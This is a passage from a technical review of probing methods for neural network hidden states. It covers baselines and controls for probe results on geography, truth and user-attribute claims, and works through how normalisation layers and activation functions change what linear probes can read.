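Garg applied the same method to three well-known claims about language models. The ceiling is unknown in these cases, so Garg set it to 1. That choice can only lower a positive U, while a floor that is too low would raise it.

Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes can read the coordinates of places from the hidden states of Llama-2. Garg's baseline for this claim uses only the spelling of the places' names, represented as counts of two- to four-character sequences.

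| Places | Floor (R²) | Probe, 7B / 70B model | U, 7B / 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |

For places across the world or the United States, hidden states give a probe much more information about location than the spelling of the place names alone. For places in New York City, they may add nothing to the spelling, since many names contain a borough or a street number.

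The world result looks less impressive against a different baseline. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced Llama-2's hidden states with static word vectors, which summarise which words tend to appear near each other in a large body of text. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, no better than Garg's spelling baseline. But vectors for whole Wikipedia articles reached 0.79, against 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude with Llama-2-7B on the same places. Llama-2 therefore closes only about half of the gap between 0.79 and a perfect 1. The comparison favours the article vectors in one respect, because each is already matched to a place, while Llama-2 must identify the place from its name.

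Much of what the probes read may be which country a place is in. Giving every place the average coordinates of its country yields an R² of 0.96 to 0.97, higher than any probe's. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true coordinates was only 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent at a time, every probe did worse than predicting the average of the held-out coordinates.

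*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a reason why word statistics contain information about where places are. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and the paper proves that such a pattern makes the coordinates linearly readable in word-embedding models. Garg's floor and Barenholtz's vectors therefore test different claims. The probes clearly read more than spelling, but it is much less clear that they read more than word associations.

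Marks and Tegmark claimed that a single direction in a model's hidden states separates true statements from false ones. A classifier that uses only a statement's wording predicts truth at close to chance on most of their datasets, but it reaches 97 to 99% accuracy on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. Testing on a different kind of statement from the training data is more informative. When trained on both sets of number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier is 49% accurate and the published probes are 97% accurate, which is strong evidence that the probes read more than wording.

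Two other probes, trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, transferred less well. The wording floor for this transfer is 0%, because every cue that a classifier learns from wording alone has the opposite meaning in the new set. The probe on a 13-billion-parameter model scored 7%, so it too had apparently learned a cue that reverses, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 55%. Normalised scores are not meaningful when the floor is this far below chance. The results suggest that what a truth probe reads depends on whether its training set separates truth from wording.

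Chen and colleagues reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's hidden states with 94 to 98% accuracy. A classifier that uses only the wording of the conversation reaches 92 to 98%, and each probe's accuracy falls within the classifier's 95% confidence interval. The conversations were synthetic, with language models playing users who had each attribute, so the text was full of clues. Garg says the scores neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot represents its user. The text classifier left only 2 to 8 percentage points for a probe to improve on, so hardly any result could have settled the question.

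### Variables that the task does not need

A probe can decode a variable better than its baseline even if the task did not require the network to learn that variable. One can test for this by training a network on data in which the variable is useless, then probing for it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Another version had the same number of examples but mixed tenses. A small MLP probe read tense from an LSTM encoder with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed-tense training (chance was 50%).

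Much of that information came from pretrained word vectors. When the word vectors were initialized randomly, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal. The researchers also inserted the letter "c" at random into half of a set of artificial strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect its presence well above chance. Smaller hidden states retained less of this information, so width affects what a probe can read even after training.

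### Shuffled training data

In June 2026 a researcher published a study of small transformers, with 0.27 to 13 million parameters, in seven domains: Othello, Bach's music, city streets, flight records, products of permutations, mazes and web-server logs. The design calls for training the same architecture on three versions of the data. The first is the real data. In the second, tokens are shuffled within each sequence, which destroys their order but keeps the same tokens together. In the third, tokens are shuffled across the whole dataset, which preserves only their overall frequencies.

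If shuffling tokens within the training sequences barely lowers a probe's score, the probe is mostly reading which tokens occur together. For the flight records, copying a hidden state from another sequence had an effect of 0.47 on the predicted phase of flight with real data, 0.31 with tokens shuffled within sequences and 0.00 with fully shuffled data. Most of the effect therefore remained without any information about order. On the city streets, probes for a location's grid cell scored 0.51 to 0.55 higher on a network trained on real data than on an untrained one, but only 0.01 higher on a network trained on fully shuffled data. However, about four fifths of the effect of copying hidden states was already present in the input vectors, before the first layer, so the result is closer to evidence of word statistics than of a computed position.

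The study's main hypothesis was that the residual stream contains a variable only if predicting the next token requires it. The author published two predictions derived from this hypothesis before training the models, and both failed. Each score is the accuracy of a small MLP probe on a trained model minus the accuracy of one on an untrained network.

| Domain | Variable | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
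| Mazes | Starting cell, late in the path | At most 0.10 | 0.152 |
| Web-server logs | Number of large responses so far | At most 0.10 | 0.291, or 0.220 with position controlled |

To choose the next step through a maze, the model needs the current cell and the goal but not the starting cell. After the first failure, the author proposed that attention carries early input tokens forward whether or not the task needs them, and called this carry-through. For the web-server logs, the revised hypothesis implied that a probe could read the size of the first response, which is in the input, but not the running count, which the model would have to compute. The first prediction held, with a difference of 0.168, but the second failed, as the table shows.

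The running count tends to rise with position, and training may make position easier to read, so the author added two position controls after the original result. One probed only at the fifth position, to hold position constant. The other used regression to remove the part of the count that position predicts, then probed for the remainder. The difference stayed above 0.10 in both. Such controls are worth planning in advance for any variable that changes steadily over a sequence, including the number of discs on a board.

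Carry-through fits how a residual stream preserves information, but the evidence for it is thin. The maze result prompted the idea, so only the first-response result tests it on new data, and the author gives it only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test. The running count may also be a poor example of a useless variable, because a visitor who has already received several large files may well request another, and the count would then help predict the next token. The reported perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was the same for real and shuffled logs. If that is right, the order of requests hardly helped the model, and the logs are a weak test of what prediction requires.

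### What each control rules out

No single control tests for every alternative explanation, and a control is often more informative when the probe fails to beat it. The table includes the untrained network for comparison.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Architecture, inputs, labels, probe | The architecture alone produces the score | What training taught the network |
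| Random label for each word | Hidden states, probe, label frequencies | The probe memorised a label for each word | Whether high control accuracy comes from the probe or from easily recognisable words |
| Labels shuffled within each position | Hidden states, probe, label frequencies at each position | The probe read only the position | Other shortcuts, such as recent moves |
| Floor from simple inputs | Variable and test examples | Those inputs explain the score | Richer inputs that the researcher did not include |
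| Ceiling from the full input | Variable and test examples | A weak hidden state explains a low score, if the ceiling is equally low | Errors in estimating the ceiling |
| Static word vectors | Variable, items, type of probe | Fixed word associations explain the score | More complex associations that depend on context |
| Training data in which the variable is constant | Architecture, task, amount of data | The variable is readable only because the task rewarded it | Whether it came from pretrained vectors or from the input |
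| Training on shuffled data | Architecture and token frequencies | Frequencies explain the score, or co-occurrence if the shuffle is within sequences | Whether the network uses the variable |
| Fixed position, or position regressed out | Network and variable | The variable merely stands in for position | Other variables that change along with it |

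## How normalisation layers change what a probe can read

An untrained control measures the effect of a whole architecture at once. Normalisation layers are a good place to start separating the effects of its components, because a short calculation shows exactly what they do to a hidden state. However, as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only a network's normalisation layers and then measures how well a linear probe reads a latent world state.

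### What each layer removes

For a hidden state h with d coordinates, RMSNorm computes

ĥⱼ = hⱼ / √(Σh²/d + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm first subtracts μ, the mean of the state's own coordinates:

ĥⱼ = (hⱼ − μ) / √(Σ(h − μ)²/d + ε)

BatchNorm, which is common in convolutional networks, treats each coordinate separately:

ĥⱼ = (hⱼ − mⱼ) / √(sⱼ² + ε)

Here mⱼ and sⱼ² are the mean and variance of coordinate j across many examples. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) points out that most normalisation layers share one formula and differ in which numbers they average. All three usually then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and some versions add a learned bias.

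RMSNorm keeps the direction of a hidden state and sets its length to √d. LayerNorm first removes the state's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), then does the same. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) writes this centring step as the projection I − **11**ᵀ/d. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* that, with the gain and bias, the outputs lie on an ellipsoid instead of a sphere.

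At inference, BatchNorm uses means and variances stored during training, so it applies the same shift and scaling to every input. It doesn't remove the length or the all-ones direction, and an unpenalised linear probe gets exactly the same R² before and after the layer unless a gain is zero. The gain and bias of the other two layers also leave this R² unchanged unless a gain is zero.

The table shows the output of each layer, without gain or bias, for three hidden states. The mean and variance for BatchNorm come from these three states.

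| Hidden state | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | BatchNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (−0.82, −0.93, −1.03) |
| (2, 4, 6) | (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (−0.59, −0.46, −0.32) |
| (11, 12, 13) | (0.91, 1.00, 1.08) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (1.41, 1.39, 1.35) |

RMSNorm maps the first two states to the same output because they differ only in length. LayerNorm maps all three to the same output because the third is the first plus 10 in every coordinate.

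### The all-ones direction

In most current transformers, every block and the output layer read the residual stream only through a normalisation layer. If that layer is LayerNorm, adding the same number to every coordinate of the stream doesn't change anything the network computes afterwards. A probe on the raw stream could still read a variable encoded in that shared offset.

Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) prove in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* that one can often move the centring step into the weights of earlier layers and replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm without changing the network's outputs. The residual stream then never receives a component along the all-ones direction. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore give different probe scores on their raw residual streams, but only for information along that direction.

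The difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm is probably small in practice. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) measured the angle between hidden states and the all-ones direction in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3. The states were close to perpendicular to that direction even in Llama 3, which uses RMSNorm and so has no centring step. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even a small component along the all-ones direction can also carry a variable that a probe reads well.

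### How RMSNorm bends a variable

Suppose that a hidden state is

h = z·u + c·v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, z is the variable, and c is the size of everything else in the state. A linear probe on h reads z perfectly. RMSNorm divides by the length of h, which is √(z² + c²), and the coordinate along u becomes

√d · z / √(z² + c²)

When z is small compared with c, the denominator hardly changes, so the normalised coordinate is nearly proportional to z. When z is large compared with c, the coordinate approaches √d times the sign of z, so differences in the size of z disappear. The table shows the best linear R² after RMSNorm when c is fixed and z is spread evenly between −a and a.

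| a divided by c | Linear R² for z |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.992 |
| 2 | 0.963 |
| 5 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 0.836 |
| 100 | 0.761 |
| No limit | 0.75 |

The last row shows the score from guessing a/2 or −a/2 based only on the sign of z. The coordinate along v does not help a linear probe, because it is the same for z and −z. However, the coordinate along u divided by the coordinate along v is z/c, so a small MLP could recover z. LayerNorm has the same effect if u and v are both perpendicular to the all-ones direction.

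In a state with hundreds of coordinates, a single variable usually accounts for only a small part of the length, so most variables should fall in the first rows of the table. Variation in c from one input to the next may matter more. After RMSNorm, what remains is roughly z/c, and a probe with fixed weights cannot undo a division by a changing number. If z is small, averages zero and is unrelated to c, the R² from this coordinate is

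1 / (1 + q²)

where q is the standard deviation of 1/c divided by its mean. A q of 0.1 gives 0.99, and a q of 0.5 gives 0.8. Other coordinates may help the probe to correct for this.

### Lengths, ratios and beliefs

RMSNorm erases a variable that a network stores only in the length of the state, like the pendulum's speed in the earlier example with (1, 1) and (3, 3). Adding a constant coordinate prevents this, because RMSNorm turns (1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 1) into (1, 1, 1) and (1.19, 1.19, 0.40). The third coordinate is now 1 in the first state and 0.40 in the second, so a linear probe can read the speed from it.

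Normalisation can also make a variable easier to read. Let the state be (r·cos θ, r·sin θ), where θ is the pendulum's angle and r is an unrelated quantity, such as the brightness of the image. If θ is spread evenly around the circle and r evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe for sin θ has an R² of 0.75, because r keeps changing the scale. RMSNorm removes r, and the R² rises to 1. More generally, RMSNorm preserves anything that depends only on the ratios between coordinates, and may make it more nearly linear.

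Belief states show how much the choice of normalisation layer can matter. An observer who assigns probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to three possible states of the world is much less certain than one who assigns (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). LayerNorm turns both into (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), because subtracting the mean of one third leaves two vectors that differ only in length. If the hidden state contained only these probabilities, LayerNorm would remove the observer's degree of confidence and keep only the direction in which the belief differs from uniform. RMSNorm would keep the two beliefs distinct because it does not subtract the mean.

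A trained network can avoid this problem by storing other things alongside the belief. The beliefs in Shai and colleagues' transformer were slightly easier to read after its last LayerNorm than before it, although that comparison changes only where the probe reads, not how the network was built.

### Indirect evidence: saturation and length in trained networks

The S-shaped curve from the example also occurs in real networks. For any single hidden state, LayerNorm is a straight-line function, since it subtracts one number and divides by another. *Transformers without Normalization* plotted LayerNorm's inputs against its outputs over many states in transformers for images, speech and image generation. The curves resembled tanh but were straighter in earlier layers. They probably bend because states with extreme coordinates also have a large spread, so LayerNorm divides them by a larger number.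 The bending therefore seems to affect mainly the largest values and the later layers.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested how much a probe needs the length. They took residual-stream states from seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and fitted three linear probes: one to the raw state, one to the state rescaled to length 1, and one to the length alone. The probes classified texts by sentiment, toxicity or truthfulness. The table shows four of the models on short film reviews (SST-2). The last column is the standard deviation of the length divided by its mean, measured at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the network.

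| Model | Raw state | Unit length | Length only | Variation in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 91.5% | 91.4% | 51.0% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 92.0% | 92.5% | 45.2% | 8.8% |

Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling the state changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, and a probe that read only the state's length was 45% to 58% accurate. For these concepts, the information is almost entirely in the state's direction, so a probe loses almost no accuracy if RMSNorm removes the length.

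This result may not extend to world states, because two-class accuracy is insensitive to changes in the length of h. A classifier whose boundary passes through the origin gives the same answer for h and for any positive multiple of h, so dividing h by its length cannot change the classifier's decisions. Predictions of a continuous variable, such as a position, do depend on the scale of h. The formula for a changing c gives an R² of about 0.99 for Llama's 8% variation in length, but only 0.78 for Gemma's 53% (assuming that the lengths follow a lognormal distribution, for which q equals the variation in length). Gemma would therefore be a good model for testing whether normalisation changes how well a probe can read continuous variables.

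The choice of tokens matters even more. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all prompt tokens, variation in the length of the activation vectors rose to 140% for the smaller Llama model in the table and 479% for the Qwen model, largely because the vector for a prompt's first token has an unusual length. A researcher comparing probes before and after a normalisation layer should leave that token out or check that it does not drive the result.

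A state's length can affect the network's output even when it does not encode a concept. Aparin and Gaintseva also pushed states towards a concept direction while holding the length fixed. At the highest strength they tested, making the states 20% longer cut the models' perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the concept.

### Where the normalisation layers sit

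The placement of the normalisation layers determines how large the rest of the state becomes. In the common Pre-LN design, each block normalises its input but can add an output of any size to the residual stream. Peri-LN, which Gemma 2 uses, normalises the output as well. Kan and colleagues derive that under Pre-LN with weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training), the stream can grow at most exponentially with the number of layers, while under Peri-LN the average size of a coordinate can grow at most linearly.

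These are upper limits, so a Pre-LN network may grow much more slowly. But if an early block writes a variable at a fixed size and later blocks increase the norm of the rest of the stream tenfold, the variable keeps its size in the raw stream while its normalised size falls to a tenth of what it was. An unpenalised probe can compensate with larger weights, but a ridge penalty limits those weights. In Peri-LN, saturation also affects what a block writes. A block that computes z·u + c·v adds the saturated version to the stream, so even a probe on the raw stream reads that version.

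Gemma's large variation in length does not contradict the slower growth of Peri-LN. Kan and colleagues' limits apply to growth from layer to layer, while Aparin and Gaintseva measured differences between inputs at a single layer. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's placement of the normalisation layers causes the variation, but they did not test this.

Researchers also have to apply the normalisation used in training. The video model V-JEPA learns to predict hidden states that have passed through LayerNorm. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) warns that researchers who leave this LayerNorm out are comparing the prediction with something the model never learned to match. A newer version, V-JEPA 2.1, joins the outputs of four blocks and normalises each one separately. A single LayerNorm over the joined vector would mix their scales.

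Feeding a model's hidden states back in from before the final normalisation layer, instead of after it, can have little effect on average task performance. *LIFE-VLR* (Lin, Shu and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models that reuse hidden states as inputs while working on an answer. The standard version, which takes the states after the final RMSNorm, averaged 50.51% on nine benchmarks. A separately trained version that takes them before the RMSNorm averaged 50.57%. On single benchmarks the difference ranged from −3.8 to +3.6 points. Both versions could adapt during training, and Lin and colleagues fitted no probe to compare them, so the result does not show whether they differed in what was linearly decodable.

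### Indirect evidence: recurrent networks without renormalisation

Normalisation matters most clearly when a network has to keep track of probabilities, because Bayes' rule ends by rescaling them. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, analyse what happens in a linear recurrent network, which updates its running state by

Hₜ = A(xₜ)·Hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

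A and B depend only on the current input, so the network cannot divide by a sum that depends on its running state.

In the example, the world has three states. At each step, half the probability of states 2 and 3 moves to state 1. The next observation then rules out state 1.

| Step | Linear network | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| Possible move | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) |
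| State 1 ruled out | (0, 1/4, 1/4) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| Possible move | (1/4, 1/8, 1/8) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) |
| State 1 ruled out | (0, 1/8, 1/8) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |

The correct belief returns to the same point after each observation, but the network's numbers halve every time. A linear probe with fixed weights would therefore read a different probability on each round, even though the ratios between the numbers stay correct. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers drop below the smallest normal value after about 125 rounds, and the ratios are eventually lost.

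Dividing the state by its sum after each observation restores the correct belief and stops the decay. RMSNorm would also stop the decay, but it divides by the length instead of the sum. If the belief in state 1 is 0, 1/2 or 1, with the rest split evenly between the other two states, RMSNorm turns the state 1 coordinate into 0, 1.41 or 1.73. A linear probe would then read a nonlinear function of the belief.

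Siems and colleagues also consider a more compact way to track a list whose items may have been swapped. For each position and item, the network stores the probability that the item is in that position. An observation such as "item 2 is in position 2" can reset that entry to 1 through the term B, so the state remains stable if observations cover every item regularly. If the same two items keep being mixed and only one is ever observed, the other's entry still halves every round.

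The problem does not arise if the input fully determines every change in the world, because no probability is then ever ruled out. It also does not arise if frequent observations reveal the complete state. The analysis is mathematical and covers two natural ways to store beliefs, with no probes on trained networks. A trained network could store beliefs differently, and many recurrent designs normalise their outputs before the next layer. A researcher who gets a low score on such a network can quickly check for the problem by dividing each stored state by its length and refitting the probe.

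### Indirect evidence: world models with built-in normalisation

The world model TD-MPC2 uses a different kind of normalisation, called SimNorm. It splits the hidden state into groups of eight coordinates and applies a softmax within each group, so the eight numbers in a group are positive and add up to one. A hidden state with 512 coordinates has 64 such groups.

SimNorm applies a softmax to each group of eight inputs. It removes one direction per group, since adding the same number to all eight inputs doesn't change the output. It retains information about the inputs' scale, since doubling them concentrates the output more on the largest. A variable carried by one coordinate still saturates. If the other seven inputs are zero, inputs of −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6 give outputs of 0.02, 0.13, 0.51, 0.89 and 0.98. A group can naturally store a belief over eight possibilities. If the previous layer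 computes the logarithms of the probabilities, even if those probabilities don't sum to one, the softmax returns the exact belief, and a linear probe can read it.

*Hamiltonian JEPA* (2026) describes a world model that applies LayerNorm without gain or bias to its encoded state, so every state vector has the same length. In PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block, linear probes' predictions correlated at 0.986 with the agent's location, 0.926 with the block's location and 0.822 with the block's angle. Squaring these gives an R² of roughly 0.97, 0.86 and 0.68. A linear probe can evidently still read continuous positions well when the length is fixed. A rival model, Sub-JEPA, scored lower on the agent's location (0.966) and higher on the block's location (0.984) and angle (0.895), but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute these differences to normalisation.

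### Changing or removing the layer

Colton's study is the closest to a direct test. I-JEPA is an image model that hides parts of an image and learns to predict their hidden states from the visible parts. Colton (2025), in *Elucidating the Role of Feature Normalization in IJEPA*, trained two small versions for 600 epochs. One had the usual LayerNorm at the output of the encoder, and the other had Dynamic Tanh, which *Transformers without Normalization* introduced as a replacement for normalisation layers:

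DyT(x) = tanh(αx)

where α is learned. Dynamic Tanh acts on each coordinate separately. It compresses large values, but whether it compresses a value does not depend on the rest of the state, and it removes neither the length nor the all-ones direction completely.

With Dynamic Tanh, a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet categories rose from 38.0% to 42.7%. Depth estimation error fell only from 0.627 to 0.616, although the abstract gives the improvement as 0.08. Colton's explanation is that image patches with longer hidden states tend to show more important parts of the image, and LayerNorm makes all hidden states equally long.

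The experiment supports the idea that an output normalisation layer can affect linear decodability, but it is limited evidence about world states. Image categories are not the state of a simulated environment. Depth is closer to one, but Colton read it with a nonlinear network. The swap also changed the model's prediction targets, so the two versions trained on different tasks, and each was run only once. The probe used the average over all patches. If Colton took the states after the output layer, patches with longer vectors would have counted for more in that average with Dynamic Tanh, which could raise the score without any single patch containing more information. Both versions kept LayerNorm in their intermediate layers.

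Other studies have changed normalisation throughout a network, but they measured task performance. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) replaces tanh with a similar S-shaped function, erf(αx + s), and reports better results than LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA sequences. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) gradually removed the LayerNorm layers from the smallest GPT-2 during further training on 500 million tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025) extended this to every size of GPT-2, and the largest model's loss rose by only 0.03.

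Some "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 lengthen the residual stream vector in directions that hardly affect which word comes next. The final LayerNorm then shrinks the vector's other components, which makes the prediction less certain. Baroni and colleagues confirmed that these neurons are inactive once LayerNorm is removed. The original network therefore uses the vector's length for at least one purpose, even if a probe can read text concepts without it.

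Baroni and colleagues released the models, so anyone can fit the same probe to GPT-2 with and without LayerNorm. But the models without it learned most of what they encode before LayerNorm was removed, so the comparison would mainly test how normalisation affects what a probe can read, not what a model learns.

For world states, TD-MPC2 is a better starting point. A researcher could train it with SimNorm, with RMSNorm and with no normalisation of its hidden state, then fit probes before and after the normalisation layer and on untrained copies of each version. The labels would be exact because the simulator provides the true positions and velocities.

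Such an experiment would also have to check that every version had learned its task. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that LayerNorm and RMSNorm mostly gave similar accuracy, though in one setting RMSNorm reached 92.5% and LayerNorm 79.9%. Without weight decay on the normalisation layers' parameters, neither version learned the task, and accuracy stayed near chance (50%). Comparing probes on those models would have measured a failure of training.

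## How activation functions change what a probe can read

An activation function changes what a linear probe can read, even though it works on each number separately and so cannot mix coordinates the way a normalisation layer does. Before any training, it limits which functions of the input a layer can supply, and during training it influences which differences between inputs the network keeps.

### Odd and even functions

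A neuron without a bias computes φ(w·x), where φ is the activation function, w holds the neuron's weights and x is the input. Tanh is an odd function, which means that tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), so the hidden state for −x is the negative of the hidden state for x. This remains true with more layers, because an odd function of an odd function is odd.

The variable z² is even, with the same value for z and −z. Suppose that x and −x are equally common among the inputs. If a probe with constant c predicts c + s for x, it must predict c − s for −x. With a true value of v in both cases, the squared errors add up to

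(v − c − s)² + (v − c + s)² = 2(v − c)² + 2s²

The term 2s² can only increase the error, so the best probe always predicts the average and has an R² of 0, however wide the layer is. The same applies to the product of two independent variables, because changing both signs leaves the product unchanged.

A ReLU layer without biases does better. A neuron with a positive weight supplies max(0, z), one with a negative weight supplies max(0, −z), and the sum of the two is |z|. Let z be uniform on [−1, 1] and write u for |z|, which is uniform on [0, 1]. Then

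Var(u) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

Cov(u, u²) = 1/4 − 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/12

Var(u²) = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45

R² = (1/12)² / (1/12 · 4/45) = 15/16

If z is uniform on [−1, 1], the best linear prediction of z² from |z| is |z| − 1/6. For the product of two such independent variables, a linear combination of four ReLU neurons gives |z₁ + z₂| − |z₁ − z₂|, which predicts the product with an R² of 0.96. If both variables are ±1, this expression is exactly twice their product. A random ReLU layer could therefore combine "mine or yours" with whose turn it is to get "black or white", while a tanh layer without biases could not.

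ReLU has the opposite weakness. It equals a/2 + |a|/2, so its odd part is linear. GELU and SiLU (a smooth function similar to GELU) also equal a/2 plus an even function. The table shows the best R² from one wide layer without biases.

| What the probe can use | z² | z³ |
|---|---|---|
| z alone | 0 | 0.84 |
| tanh layer | 0 | close to 1 |
| ReLU layer | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| GELU layer | close to 1 | 0.84 |

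Biases remove these limits. The sum tanh(1 + z) + tanh(1 − z) is even, and it predicts z² with an R² above 0.99. With random biases, the random-features argument applies to both tanh and ReLU. Asymmetric inputs also break the pattern. For example, pixel brightness is never negative, so −x never occurs.

The effect matters most for untrained controls, because many networks start with all their biases at zero. For example, a pendulum's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its velocity, so if the inputs are symmetric, a probe for kinetic energy would score 0 on an untrained tanh network with zero biases. The trained network's entire score would then seem to come from learning. Repeating the control with random biases would show how much of that score the architecture can produce without training.

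### Four clusters and four measures

In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) studied what training adds. They generated four clusters of noisy inputs, each around a random point, and trained a network with one hidden layer to output 0 for two clusters and 1 for the other two. They compared tanh with ReLU using four kinds of measure.

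One measure was linear decoding. Four clusters can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the network learns only one of these splits. If a linear classifier can also read the other two from the hidden state, that state still distinguishes clusters that share a label.

Kernel alignment compares whole sets of hidden states. After subtracting the mean, one takes the inner product of the hidden states for every pair of inputs and arranges the results in a matrix K. The alignment of two such matrices is

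Tr(K₁K₂) / √(Tr(K₁K₁) · Tr(K₂K₂))

Alleman and colleagues compared the hidden-state matrix with the label matrix (target alignment) and with the raw-input matrix (input alignment).

The parallelism score measures whether a variable has the same direction in the hidden states under all conditions. For example, an object might move left or right on a light or dark background. One averages the hidden states for each of the four combinations, then subtracts the "left" average from the "right" average for each background. The score is the cosine between the two differences. With more conditions, it is the average cosine over all pairs of differences.

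Cross-condition generalisation tests the same property by training a classifier to tell left from right on light backgrounds only and measuring its accuracy on dark ones.

Two arrangements of the four averages show how these measures differ from ordinary decoding. *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) uses the same two arrangements.

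| | Corners of a square | Corners of a tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|
| Direction readable | Yes | Yes |
| Background readable | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusive-or of the two readable | No | Yes |
| Parallelism score | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-condition accuracy | 100% | 50% |

A probe for only direction or background, tested under the same conditions it was trained on, cannot show which shape the clusters form. When they form a tetrahedron, a probe can read every split of the clusters, but a probe fitted on light backgrounds is useless on dark ones.

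For intermediate cases, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give an approximate formula for the error rate in the new condition:

error ≈ Φ(−α · D / 2σ)

Here α is the parallelism score, D the distance between the two averages in the new condition, σ the spread of the hidden states along the probe's direction, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If D is 4σ, the error is 2% when α is 1, 16% when α is 0.5 and 50% when α is 0. The formula assumes the researcher recentres the probe for the new condition.

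### What tanh and ReLU networks kept

The tanh and ReLU networks both learned the task, and the trained split became easier to read in both. The tanh networks' hidden states came to resemble the labels, with high target alignment, parallelism and cross-condition accuracy, while the ReLU networks preserved more of the inputs' arrangement. Linear classifiers could read the untrained splits well in both, but training made those splits more readable in the ReLU networks and less readable in the tanh networks.

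Alleman and colleagues explain the difference from the way gradient descent updates a neuron's input weights:

Δw = Σ εᵢ · φ′(w·xᵢ) · xᵢ

The sum runs over the inputs xᵢ. The factor εᵢ is the network's error on that input times the neuron's output weight, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function at the neuron's current response. An input moves w towards itself if the neuron should respond to it more, and away if the neuron should respond less. An input has no influence on w if the slope is zero.

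Suppose a neuron should respond to clusters A and B but not to C and D. By chance, its starting weights give a response of 1.5 to A and −0.2 to B.

| Cluster | w·x | Slope of ReLU | Slope of tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1 | 0.18 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.96 |

Clusters A and B have the same label. With ReLU, A contributes its full gradient to the neuron's weights and B contributes none, so the neuron specialises in A. Another neuron with different starting weights specialises in B. Because different neurons respond to the two clusters, a probe can still tell them apart. With tanh, the gradient from B is more than five times as large as the gradient from A, because the curve is already nearly flat where the neuron responds to A. The response to B catches up, and the weights settle near the direction A + B − C − D, along which A and B produce about the same response.

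For this analysis, Alleman and colleagues fixed the output weights at +1 or −1 and assumed equal errors on all clusters. Networks with trainable output weights behaved essentially the same way.

Unlike ReLU, tanh is odd (tanh(−x) = −tanh(x)) and flat at both ends. To find out which property matters more for what a network keeps during training, Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU at 1, which makes it flat at both ends but not odd. The capped networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect. What a network keeps during training therefore depends mainly on flatness at both ends. Tanh's failure to supply z² before training comes from its oddness, so a capped ReLU should not share it.

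### Where the difference fades

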